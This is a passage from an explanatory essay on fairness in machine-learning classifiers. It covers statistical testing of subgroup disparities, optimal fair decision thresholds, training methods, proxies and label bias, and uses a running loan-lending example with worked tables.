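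The pessimist's approach gives the lender a reason to collect data, but a tiny subgroup can give any model a very low score. On the German credit data, the pessimist's score was 12% because of a subgroup of two young men. On another dataset, a subgroup of one person produced a score below zero, which is impossible for an accuracy. Even in less extreme cases, the approach requires a lot of data. If the classifier accepts 80% of a subgroup's creditworthy members, the pessimist needs a sample of at least 44 such members to conclude that the true rate is above 70%.

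Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's approach may suit riskier uses. When data is missing, the optimist's rule leaves bad treatment of small subgroups undetected, whereas the pessimist's rule may force the organisation to hold back a good model. The organisation can usually do more about the lack of data, which seems to me a good reason to put the burden on it wherever a wrong decision does serious harm.

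### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) presume fairness unless there is evidence against it. Their null hypothesis is that a subgroup's selection rate equals that of everyone else. They sort people into four cells (accepted or refused, inside or outside the subgroup) and choose the test method according to the number of people in the smallest cell.

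If every cell has at least 30 people, the auditor uses the ordinary confidence interval based on the standard error. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the rates and updates it with the data. The default prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary accepted person and one imaginary refused person to each side of the comparison. The auditor then draws many pairs of rates from the updated belief and computes the gap in each pair. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation.

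The same method works for true positive rates. It also fixes the problem with the older women, whose fifty acceptances out of fifty now give an interval from about 93% to almost 100%.

The method can also be used to calculate in advance which subgroups are too small for the test to detect any disadvantage. If a model refuses 90% of everyone, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the test to detect a disadvantage. A simple calculation gives the same limit, since the probability that all 35 would be refused by chance is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the error that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in each direction. An employer that hires one applicant in ten could therefore reject every member of a subgroup of 30 without failing the test. If the model refuses half of everyone, a subgroup of ten is large enough if nine of them are refused.

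Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed tolerance of 10 points on the Adult data and on COMPAS, the criminal risk data. They split each dataset at random 20 times and trained a new model each time. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded 10 points in roughly half of the splits, so the result under the fixed tolerance depended on the split. The test never found a violation for that subgroup. For a large Adult subgroup, the gap stayed below 10 points, but the test found it significant.

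That second result is less clearly an advantage. If selection rates in the Adult data are around 30%, a gap of less than one point between older white men and everyone else is statistically significant. The difference is real, but few people would call a model unfair because of it. Ferrara and colleagues present their method as replacing an arbitrary threshold, though the 5% significance level is also a convention. The method does remove the need to guess how much of a gap is noise, but it doesn't settle how large a real gap has to be before it matters, which is what the tolerance ε was for.

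### Testing many subgroups at once

An auditor who tests one subgroup of a perfectly fair classifier at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. With 228 subgroups, she should expect about 11 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The lender accepts 60% of creditworthy younger women and 82.9% of other creditworthy applicants, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 500 tries. With four subgroups, the corrected limit is one in 80, so the gap is still statistically significant. With the 2,592 subgroups of the European list discussed earlier, the limit is about one in 52,000, and the same gap is no longer significant. Himmelreich and colleagues treat overlapping subgroups as a problem for this correction. Its guarantee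 still holds when subgroups overlap, but it becomes stricter than necessary, because tests that share many people tend to produce the same false alarms. A milder alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups an auditor flags.

No correction avoids the need for data. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that any reliable test of the largest gap, using ordinary random samples, needs a number of records that grows in proportion to the number of groups. They propose testing a quantity that in effect averages the gaps of the worst-treated share of groups. The number of records needed then grows only with the square root of the number of groups, and for 2,592 groups that square root is about 51. If the auditor can choose whom to sample and can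 get two records from any group, the number of records needed does not depend on the number of groups. However, a test of this average may miss one badly treated subgroup among thousands.

### Counting only the certain part of a gap

A test gives a yes or a no, which is a poor way to compare two models. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the November 2026 study whose averaged measure came up earlier, replaces the verdict with a quantity it calls significant excess. The auditor puts an interval around a subgroup's gap and takes the distance from zero to the nearer end. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. For the lender's true positive rates, with intervals from the size-adaptive method, this gives:

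| Subgroup | True positive rate | Everyone else | Gap, in points | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 60% | 82.9% | −22.9 | −37 to −9 | 9 |
| Older women | 100% | 77.1% | +22.9 | 15 to 26 | 15 |
| Younger men | 86.7% | 76% | +10.7 | 3 to 18 | 3 |
| Older men | 73.3% | 84% | −10.7 | −19 to −2 | 2 |

The average over the four subgroups is about 7 points. With a tenth of the data, all four intervals include zero, and the average falls to zero even though the rates are unchanged.

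Older women's advantage has a higher excess than younger women's equally large disadvantage, because a rate near 100% has less sampling error. The excess measures how much disparity the auditor can be sure of, so it should not be used to rank who is worst off. The intervals are also not corrected for the number of subgroups, so a few subgroups will show an excess by chance, and even a perfectly fair model will have an average excess slightly above zero.

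### SAFER

The study's second proposal applies the same idea to training. A common way to train a fairer classifier is to add a penalty for group gaps to its prediction error (see the next section). Most such penalties treat a gap among five people the same as a gap among five thousand, so the model can use capacity to close gaps that are only noise. The study's term for this is fairness overfitting. SAFER, short for Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer, penalises only the part of each subgroup's gap that exceeds about two standard errors.

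Several details make this workable:

- Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly as the model changes, but accept-or-refuse decisions jump. SAFER replaces the jump at a score of one half with a steep curve. The raw scores would be a poor substitute, because two groups scoring 0.49 and 0.51 differ by 2 points in score and by 100 points in decisions.
- It derives the threshold from a likelihood ratio, which compares how well one shared rate explains the data with how well two separate rates do. This avoids dividing by a standard error that can collapse to zero, as it does for 50 out of 50.
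- It treats the threshold as fixed within each training step, so the model has no incentive to lower the penalty by making a gap less certain when it could make it smaller.
- A small extra penalty applies to every gap, certain or not, because the main one fades as a gap nears its threshold.

If every gap is well below its threshold, the model from ordinary training is also nearly optimal for SAFER, so the method should do little harm where the data show no clear unfairness.

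The hardest test trained on only a tenth of the Adult data, which gave 4,522 records for 228 subgroups defined by race, sex, age and country of origin. Each person belongs to 15 overlapping subgroups, so the average subgroup had about 300 records, though many had far fewer. The study scored models by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives everyone a probability of 50% scores 0.693.

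For each method, the study took the best model whose average significant excess was at most half that of ordinary training. SAFER had a log loss of 0.383, against 0.411 for the closest rival, which penalises squared gaps whether or not they are certain. Three older methods never met this limit. Ordinary training had a log loss of about 0.33 in a smaller set of runs, so even SAFER's predictions were noticeably worse. SAFER's lead over the closest rival was narrower on the other four datasets, for example 0.625 against 0.634 on COMPAS.

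Much of the lead on Adult seems to come from the smooth curve. Switching it off raised log loss from about 0.43 to 0.57 at the same low level of unfairness. Switching off just the significance threshold changed the results on Adult only when the penalty was strong, and it did not change the results on COMPAS.

The significance threshold helped on the German credit data, where the model trained on 500 records and the other half of the data had about 31 subgroups to audit. On average, the auditor could certify a violation in only 0.3 of those subgroups. With the threshold, SAFER kept log loss at about 0.53, the level of ordinary training, even under a strong penalty. Without it, the model was penalized for gaps that were mostly chance, and log loss rose to 0.60 and then to 0.69 as the penalty grew. At 0.69, the model was no better than one that gives everyone even odds.

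The researchers also used artificial data to test small subgroups with a real gap. At similar log loss, the rival penalty shrank the gap in the smallest subgroups by 9 points on the training records but by less than 4 on new people. SAFER shrank it by about 10 points on the training records and 7 on new people. The larger reduction on training records matches fairness overfitting, though the difference between the methods in the excess that remained was not statistically significant.

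### When "not significant" passes for "fair"

In the same artificial setting, the researchers set the true positive rate to 70% in some subgroups and 85% elsewhere. The test found this 15-point gap significant 9% of the time with about 5 positive members per subgroup, about half the time with 30, and 95% of the time with 120. An organisation that reported "no significant disparity" for the smallest subgroups would have missed a real gap in every one of them, even though the test result supported its report.

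SAFER builds this uncertainty into the model. When it cannot certify a gap, it does much less to close it, which mostly affects small subgroups. Weighting gaps by subgroup size also gives small subgroups less protection, but SAFER can certify a gap later, as data accumulate. A looser significance level would protect small subgroups better but reduce accuracy somewhat.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating an uncertified subgroup as unresolved. It also recommends that auditors publish the raw gaps, intervals and subgroup counts next to the excess, along with the smallest gap the test could have detected. Ferrara and colleagues add that an auditor can hide bias by choosing which measure to report, and they urge auditors to report every measure they test.

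Suppose the auditor allows gaps of up to 10 points in either direction. She can call a subgroup's treatment unfair if its whole interval lies outside that range, and fair if the whole interval lies inside it. Otherwise the case is unresolved. She can call only the older women's treatment unfair, because their advantage exceeds 10 points across the whole interval. The younger women's interval starts at 9 points, so she can be confident that the lender disadvantages them, but not quite that the gap exceeds 10 points. The men's case is also unresolved. To call a subgroup's treatment fair, she would need at least 62 creditworthy members in it, even if their rate exactly matched an 80% rate for everyone else.

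The Adult data contain only nine high-earning younger Black women, too few for any test to give a useful answer. More records would help. Pooling this subgroup with similar ones might also help, but it can hide the difference the auditor is looking for. The auditor can also examine how the classifier works, including which features it uses and how they relate to the protected attributes. For example, the lender's auditor can see that a rule refuses everyone with a career break, and ask who tends to have one, without a large sample of younger women.

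## How is a classifier trained to keep group differences small?

A lender that has measured a gap between groups will usually want to shrink it while still predicting well who will repay. In fairness-aware learning, this is a constrained optimization problem: the goal is to find the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes among all those whose gaps stay within the tolerance.

minimise P(ŷ ≠ y), subject to |Dₖ| ≤ ε for every group difference Dₖ on the list

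Each Dₖ is the general measure for a particular event, condition and group. Statistical parity between men and women needs one such limit, and equalised odds needs two. Lowering ε can only remove classifiers from the search, so the lowest achievable error stays the same or rises.

### The most accurate rule under statistical parity

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's probability η of being creditworthy and may take sex into account. Accepting an applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η. Accepting rather than refusing therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η. This is negative when η is above one half, which is the usual cut-off when there is no fairness limit.

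Each acceptance also moves the gap in selection rates, D = P(ŷ = + | g) − P(ŷ = + | ḡ). If g is women, one more accepted woman raises D by 1/400, and one more accepted man lowers it by 1/600. The standard method for such problems puts a price λ on the gap and minimises

err(f) + λ · D

with no limit at all. This sum is a total over applicants, so the lender can minimise it one applicant at a time:

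accept a member of g if η > 1/2 + λ / (2P(g))

accept anyone else if η > 1/2 − λ / (2P(ḡ))

When g has the lower selection rate, λ is negative and g's cut-off falls. These cut-offs minimize err + λ · D, so no rule with an equally small gap can make fewer mistakes. The lender uses the λ closest to zero that brings the gap within ε. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the rule using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best statistical test with a given rate of false alarms.

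Women are 40% of the lender's applicants. With λ = −0.08, the cut-off is 0.5 − 0.08/0.8 = 0.40 for women and 0.5 + 0.08/1.2 = 0.567 for men. Accepting a woman at 0.40 adds 0.2 expected mistakes and raises the women's acceptance rate by a quarter of a point. Refusing a man at 0.567 adds 0.133 and lowers the men's rate by a sixth of a point. Either change adds 0.8 expected mistakes for each point by which it narrows the gap. If the two figures differed, the lender could keep the same gap with fewer mistakes by making more of the change with the lower figure and less of the other.

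To see the effect on people, suppose that the lender's estimates look like this:

| Applicants | Probability of repaying | People | Of whom creditworthy | Accepted at 0.5 | Accepted at the new cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Above 0.5 | 140 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Women | 0.45 | 20 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Women | Below 0.40 | 240 | 11 | No | No |
| Men | Above 0.567 | 240 | 207 | Yes | Yes |
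| Men | 0.55 | 60 | 33 | Yes | No |
| Men | Below 0.5 | 300 | 60 | No | No |

The new cut-offs accept 160 women and 240 men, 40% of each sex, so the 15-point gap is gone. Mistakes rise from 200 to 208. The classifier also no longer satisfies equal opportunity, which it met exactly before, because it now accepts 89% of creditworthy women and 69% of creditworthy men.

The lender ends up accepting the top 40% of each sex. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, prove the general result. Under exact statistical parity, the cut-off on η differs between groups, but the cut-off on an applicant's rank within the group is the same in every group, and the rule never prefers a weaker applicant to a stronger one from the same group.

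Other definitions give other cut-offs. For equal opportunity, one more acceptance moves the gap only if the applicant is creditworthy, so its effect is proportional to η, and the cut-off becomes

P(g, y = +) / (2P(g, y = +) − λ)

for g, with +λ and the other group's share in the second cut-off. Creditworthy women are 10% of the lender's applicants and creditworthy men are 30%. A λ of −0.05 would therefore give cut-offs of 0.40 for women and 0.545 for men. If a bad loan costs more than a lost customer, a higher number replaces the one half.

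### Before, during or after training

A real lender can only estimate η from past records. It can apply the fairness limit to those records, during training, or to the finished classifier.

The oldest method of changing the records is to weight them. Kamiran and Calders, whose statement of the problem came up at the start, multiply each record by P(s) · P(y) / P(s, y), which makes the label independent of the group. For the lender, a creditworthy woman counts 1.6 times and a creditworthy man 0.8 times, and the weighted base rate is 40% for both sexes. This does not guarantee equal predictions, because education, income and everything else in u still differ between men and women. Zeng and colleagues instead work backwards from the cut-offs they want:

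1. Choose a λ and compute the two cut-offs.
2. In each group, sample creditworthy records in proportion to one minus the cut-off, and the others in proportion to the cut-off. For women at 0.40 the factors are 0.6 and 0.4.
3. Train any ordinary classifier on the new sample.
4. Measure its gap, adjust λ, and repeat until the gap is within ε.

The sampling in step 2 multiplies every woman's odds of being creditworthy by 1.5, so a woman whose true probability is 0.40 has a probability of 0.5 in the new data. An ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.5 therefore reproduces the fair rule. Step 4 is a simple search because the gap moves in only one direction as λ rises.

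A developer can intervene during training by adding a penalty for group gaps to the prediction error, as SAFER does, but a fixed penalty doesn't directly control the size of the remaining gap. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) sets the tolerance first and lets the algorithm find the penalty. It treats training as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks a penalty weight for each fairness limit. At λ = −0.08, for instance, accepting a woman subtracts 0.2 mistakes from the first player's total and accepting a man adds 0.133. With the weights fixed, the first player's problem is ordinary cost-sensitive learning, which existing software can solve. The second player then raises the weight on every limit that the new classifier breaks. The algorithm alternates these moves until neither player could do better by more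 than a preset margin.

Training produces a collection of classifiers, one from each round, and the lender draws one at random for each applicant. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers. *FIFA* (2022) explains that with only a few limits, a developer can instead try a grid of penalty weights and keep the best single classifier. *FIFA* also adapts the game so that fairness carries over better to new data, and bounds the number of rounds this version needs. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of limits, so using thousands of them is practical, but it quadruples each time the stopping margin halves. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game to labels with more than two values and to several fairness definitions at once.

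Predictive parity does not fit this scheme. The denominator of precision is the number of accepted people, which changes with the classifier, so the gap is not a simple total over applicants. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) get around this in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* by solving a family of simpler problems, each of which requires every group's rate to lie between a fixed lower and upper bound.

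The third option keeps the trained model and changes only how its scores are turned into decisions. Hardt and colleagues work out each group's true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. For equal opportunity, the lender finds the cut-off in each group that gives the same true positive rate, and chooses the rate with the lowest total cost. Equalised odds is harder because both rates must match across groups, and there may be no pair of cut-offs, one per group, that achieves this. The lender then uses two cut-offs in a group. It accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between at random with a fixed probability.

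Adjusting the cut-offs after training requires only the score, group and true label of some past applicants, so a company can do it with a model it bought. Hardt and colleagues also prove that training first and adjusting later loses little accuracy, provided the score is close to the true probabilities. If the score predicts poorly for one group, no choice of cut-offs can fix that.

### When the classifier may not use the attribute

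A lender with one cut-off for women and another for men is openly treating people differently by sex, which US credit law and many other rules restrict. It might therefore train with the sex column but leave it out when it decides. The price argument still works, except that the lender no longer knows whether an acceptance will raise the women's rate or the men's. It has to use the probabilities given the applicant's features u:

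accept if η(u) > 1/2 + (λ/2) · [ P(g | u) / P(g) − P(ḡ | u) / P(ḡ) ]

There is now one rule for everybody, but its cut-off depends on how strongly the features suggest that the applicant is a woman. The career breaks and part-time work from the earlier example show how this plays out, again with λ = −0.08:

| What the features show | Probability of being a woman | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Career break and part-time work | 95% | 0.41 |
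| Career break | 80% | 0.43 |
| Nothing that distinguishes the sexes | 40% | 0.50 |
| No career break | 23% | 0.53 |

The best attribute-blind classifier uses proxies for the protected attribute because they help it meet the fairness limit. A career break lowers an applicant's bar even if it has nothing to do with repayment. If the lender went by career breaks alone, the 60 men who have had one would face a lower bar, and the 160 women who have not would face a higher bar than if the lender had ignored fairness. Gaucher and colleagues observe that this explains why algorithms in earlier experiments learned to infer the attribute when they were forbidden to use it.

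They also show that the lender cannot guess each applicant's sex and apply the two-cut-off rule to the guess, because the result does not in general satisfy statistical parity. The attribute-blind rule can never be more accurate than the attribute-aware one at the same tolerance, since a lender who knows each applicant's sex could always ignore it. Leaving the column out therefore reduces accuracy somewhat and replaces an explicit distinction between women and men with an implicit one that is sometimes applied to the wrong people. The benefit is mainly legal, since the decision no longer takes the applicant's sex as an input. It is far from obvious whether that should satisfy a law against unequal treatment.

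### Several protected attributes

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extend the rule to every combination of attributes. They limit the distance between each subgroup's rate and the overall rate, and each subgroup m has its own price λₘ. For statistical parity with the attributes available, their result reduces to a cut-off for each subgroup:

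1/2 + λₘ / P(m) − Λ, where Λ is the sum of all the prices

(The multipliers here are on half the scale of the λ above.) Suppose the lender allows the selection rate of each of its four subgroups to differ from the overall rate by at most 10 percentage points. Only younger women, at 14 points, exceed this limit, so only their multiplier differs from zero. If it is −0.02, their cut-off is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.42. Everyone else's cut-off rises to 0.52, because accepting anyone else raises the overall rate that younger women's rate has to get closer to.

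Setting limits on each attribute separately gives a different rule, in which an applicant's cut-off is one half plus a shift for sex plus a shift for age. Younger women get the sum of the two shifts, with no separate adjustment for their subgroup. The lender already meets equal opportunity limits on sex and on age, so imposing them would leave every cut-off unchanged and would not help younger women.

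The same approach covers ratios, where each subgroup's rate must be at least some fraction of the overall rate. When the classifier cannot use the attributes, it weights each subgroup's adjustment by the probability that the applicant belongs to that subgroup. Yang and colleagues tested both versions on the Adult and COMPAS data, with sex and race as attributes. In most cases their methods balanced accuracy and fairness better than the approach of Agarwal and colleagues, especially when the classifier could not use the attributes. Withholding the attributes worsened results more on COMPAS, the smaller dataset, probably because it had too little data to estimate membership probabilities well. The same problem should arise in data with many small subgroups.

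### When adjusting the cut-offs helped and when it did harm

The theory assumes good estimates of η, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) shows how much can go wrong without them. Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn that adjusts cut-offs in the manner of Hardt and colleagues, on eight prediction tasks, including rearrest, bar exams, loans and school grades. Two of the tasks used the same law school records, so there were seven independent sources. Narla trained two or three standard models for each task, giving 21 pairs of model and task, and compared the largest gap in selection rates before and after the adjustment.

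Where the gap started above 20 points, the adjustment narrowed it in 9 of 14 pairs. Where it started below 5 points, the adjustment widened it in 3 of 4. Some of the results, in points:

| Task and model | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 | |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 | 18.7 (from 38.5), without groups under 30 people |
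| School grades, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | 0.7, with cut-offs chosen on separate records |
| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 1.8 | 1.9 | |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 | |

The adjustment failed to narrow five of the large gaps, but each failure reversed under one of the two checks. The COMPAS test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move the Native American rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the adjustment narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. The remaining failure was with a random forest, a model that fits its training records almost perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those records did not work well on other data. Choosing them on held-out records nearly closed the gap.

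The three cases of harm in nearly fair models are weaker evidence than they seem. One is a change from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two come from the farm loans, where the groups are types of business, and even there the gap stayed small. Measuring the gap before trying to fix it is still sensible, since adjusting a model with hardly any gap can achieve little and may mostly fit noise. Narla also found that identical runs gave different results until he fixed the random seed inside the tool, which chooses at random between cut-offs, as the method prescribes. A lender using it would need to record the random choice for each applicant if it wanted to explain a refusal later.

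### Building the limit into a pretrained model

Each of these methods has to be trained again for every new dataset. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables. The user shows it some labelled records, and it predicts labels for new ones with no further training, so the user has no training step in which to limit group differences. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026), Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues therefore build fairness into the pretraining.

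FairTFM learns from synthetic tables, each with a randomly chosen column serving as the protected attribute. The network has one output that predicts the label and another that predicts the protected attribute. Training improves the second output as usual but reverses its gradient before passing it to the rest of the network, which therefore learns to supply less information about the attribute. A user only has to mark the protected column in the example records, and the model does not need that column for new applicants.

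Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from American census surveys, which combined five prediction problems, three attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. The strongest ordinary foundation models were the most accurate and the least fair. Compared with the best of them, versions of FairTFM reduced the gaps by 32% to 75% and lost 2% to 11% of accuracy. Results were similar on twelve tasks from other sources. FairTFM is a much smaller network than the models it was compared with, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to its size rather than to fairness.

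A fairer comparison is with models trained under a fairness limit for the task at hand. On income prediction in Alabama, FairTFM roughly matched models trained with the method of Agarwal and colleagues when the attribute was sex. When it was age, the specially trained models did better on equal opportunity and equalised odds. On the twelve other tasks, that method lowered one model's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70, while a mild version of FairTFM stayed at 0.803. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

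FairTFM does not let the user set a tolerance for the gap between groups. The user instead chooses among versions pretrained with different penalties and measures the gap afterwards. FairTFM may also still rely on proxies for the protected attribute. Under the strongest penalty, a separate model could barely recover the attribute from the network's internal representation, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. But a network that does not see sex may first have to infer it in order to cancel its effect on predictions, as the best attribute-blind rule does.

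### The cost in accuracy

Zeng and colleagues prove that for every gap that is a simple total over applicants, each further point of reduction adds at least as many mistakes as the one before. In the lender's example, accepting the 20 women at 0.45 narrows the gap from 15 points to 10 and adds two mistakes, or 0.4 per point. Refusing the 60 men at 0.55 closes the remaining 10 points and adds six mistakes, or 0.6 per point. A tolerance slightly above zero therefore avoids the reductions that add the most mistakes per point.

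For exact statistical parity, Gaucher and colleagues give the total cost as a formula. Replace each applicant's η by a fair score f*, the average of the η values that people of the same rank have in each group, weighted by group size. The cost is

E|η − 1/2| − E|f* − 1/2|

This is the amount by which the fair scores are, on average, closer to one half, where the lender is least sure. It can't exceed the average distance between η and f*, so parity reduces accuracy only slightly when the groups' scores are already similar. Equalised odds affects accuracy differently because it always permits a perfect classifier. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage, since better predictions mean less accuracy has to be given up.

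The measured loss of accuracy from reducing group differences varies a great deal. In Narla's study, three models on the law school data all removed more than 95% of the gap, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15. These losses overstate the effect of the fairness limit by an unknown amount, because the tool also switched the objective from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives both true labels equal weight however rare one of them is. Narla did not run the tool with the new objective and no fairness limit, which would have separated the two effects.

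### Making the better-off group worse off

Of the 15 points that the lender closed, 10 came from refusing men. Twenty women gained a loan and 60 men lost one, including 33 who would have repaid. This happened because the method shrinks the difference in the way that adds the fewest mistakes, which here was mostly to take loans away. Closing the gap without refusing any men would have meant lending to 40 more women, at most 11 of them creditworthy. That would have added at least 18 mistakes, whereas refusing the 60 men added six. Philosophers call equality of this kind levelling down, and many doubt that it is an improvement when the worse-off group gains little or nothing.

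Equalised odds can be worse. In the earlier example, where group A is easy to judge and group B is hard, equalising the error rates would mean deciding three quarters of A's applications by coin toss. A's error rate would rise from 10% to 40%, and nobody in B would be better off. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that under equalised odds the worst-served group sets the performance for everyone. They reply, as with equal error rates, that this gives the lender a reason to collect better data. If the lender can't get that data, the extra errors for A's applicants benefit nobody.

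Something similar happened with real records in Narla's consumer loan data. The positive class is "will default", and one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, when only 20% defaulted. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would record a success, although poor borrowers were far more likely to be flagged than before. Some of the rise in flagging probably came from the switch to balanced accuracy.

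The main reply is that nothing forces anyone to constrain a difference. A developer can require a minimum rate for each group instead:

P(ŷ = + | g) ≥ m for every group g

Celis and colleagues place lower and upper bounds on each group's rate, and dropping the upper bounds leaves a minimum for each group. A group below the minimum then gets a lower cut-off, and every other group keeps the cut-off of one half. If the lender requires a selection rate of at least 40% for each sex, it accepts the 20 women at 0.45, makes two more mistakes, and refuses no one it accepted before. A minimum can also apply to the true positive rate. Requiring 75% in each of the four subgroups would mean accepting at least eight more creditworthy younger women and three more creditworthy older men. If the positive label is harmful, as with predicted default, the limit should be a maximum.

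A minimum rate leaves some of the gap open, 10 points in this case. This won't satisfy someone who objects to the inequality itself, perhaps because men and women use their loans to compete for the same houses. Minimum rates also protect the better-off group only if the lender can make more loans. A university with 500 places has to reject someone for each extra student it admits, so raising one group's rate lowers another's however it writes the constraint. If the total is fixed and the classifier can't use the attribute, a lower bar for people whose data resemble women's means a higher bar for others, including some women.

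## What does the setup leave out?

A lender that trains a model under a fairness constraint enforces the constraint on its own records. The setup assumes that each record has one correct label and one decision, but real labels can be wrong or missing, and applicants often face several decisions in a row. Auditors in this setup compare group averages, which don't show how the lender treats two similar people or why the groups differ.

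### When the true label is wrong

Suppose the lender's "creditworthy" labels came from analysts who read old files and underrated women. The analysts recorded 300 women as not creditworthy, 40 of whom would have repaid. The classifier learned from these labels and refuses all 40.

| Women | On paper | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 100 | 140 |
| Creditworthy and accepted | 80 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 57.1% |
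| False positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 60/260 = 23.1% |

The men's true positive rate is 80%, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly on paper and misses it by 23 points in fact.

How much the wrong labels distort the women's true positive rate depends on how many of the mislabelled women the classifier accepts. If it accepts a share a of them, the women's real true positive rate is (80 + 40a)/140. At a = 80%, the wrong labels don't distort the measure. But a classifier trained to copy the analysts will usually reject the women they underrated.

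If the lender improved its classifier to recognise and accept these 40 women, its records would show 40 more mistakes and a false positive rate of 33% for women against 20% for men. An auditor checking equalised odds would report a violation.

Researchers rarely know that labels are biased, except in audit studies, where they send employers invented applications that differ, on average, only in the attribute of interest. One study of age discrimination sent about 40,000 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The résumés were comparable, so unbiased employers would have called back both groups equally often.

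Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, trained classifiers to predict these callbacks, as a firm automating its past decisions would. They measured the false positive rate of younger applicants minus that of older ones, so a positive gap favours younger applicants. They also applied a common remedy, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both groups had the same callback rate. Measured against the employers' decisions, a random forest trained this way had a gap of −3.1 points, slightly in favour of older applicants. When the researchers corrected the labels in the test data, the gap for the same training method became +4.2 points. For a neural network it was +9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%.

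To correct the labels, they estimated each applicant's chance of a callback at the recorded age and again with the age group switched. They then changed callbacks to refusals for the younger applicants who had benefited most from being young, and refusals to callbacks for some older applicants, until the two age groups had equal callback rates.

The experiment justifies the equal rates, but a model determines which labels to change, so the 9.5 points are an estimate. The printed algorithm also picks the older applicants whom age had hurt least, while the text describes the opposite, probably because of a misprint. The classifiers predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, with an AUC below 0.6. The evidence that biased labels can reverse the sign of a gap therefore seems stronger than the evidence for the gap's exact size.

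Training on corrected labels as well reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about one point. Sariola and colleagues knew the two groups deserved equal rates because other researchers had written the résumés that way. The lender can't correct its labels the same way, because real men and women may differ in how many can repay.

### When the lender sees the label only for people it accepts

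The lender could ignore the analysts and use actual repayment as its label, but it observes repayment only for people who got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is zero for every classifier. The lender's records contain 80 creditworthy women and 240 creditworthy men, all of whom it accepted, so the acceptance rate among creditworthy people in those records is 100% for both groups.

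An obvious remedy is to train a second model on the accepted applicants and let it fill in the missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues work out the error this introduces. For one group, let r be the refusal rate, e the amount by which the second model overstates the share of creditworthy people among the refused, and q the group's base rate after the labels are filled in. Then

measured true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − r·e/q)

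Of the women the lender accepts, 57% are creditworthy, so a model trained on them may well overestimate how many of the rest are. Suppose it labels 60 of the 260 refused women creditworthy, when only 20 are. Then r is 0.65, e is 40/260 and q is 140/400, and the measured rate is 57% instead of 80%. If the model labels men correctly, the auditor reports a gap of 23 points that doesn't exist.

A model that underestimates how many refused applicants would have repaid can hide a real gap. If 60 of the refused women would have repaid, as in the example with the analysts, a model that identifies only 20 of them brings the measured rate back to 80%.

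Valdrighi and colleagues therefore split the tolerance. The accuracy gap stays within ε if the measured gap and the difference in r·e between the groups each stay within ε/2. Equal opportunity needs tighter limits. The auditor can't observe e, but she can estimate it from accepted people by giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. This estimate works only if the lender has accepted some people like the refused, so the lender has to occasionally accept applicants it would normally refuse. In partly artificial environments, an algorithm built on this idea came close to the fairness and performance of one with access to every label.

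If the lender explored by giving loans to 26 refused women at random, about two would repay and 24 would default. Lending only to applicants just below the cut-off is safer, but it provides little information about those far below it.

### When one decision follows another

One decision can change the data for the next. A refused loan applicant, for example, builds no repayment history and may return next year with a thinner credit file. In hiring, each stage leads directly to the next. Roy and colleagues use the term sequential discrimination for disadvantage that arises over several incidents, on the same or different grounds. Lawyers usually examine each incident separately, and in hiring they tend to look at the final rejection.

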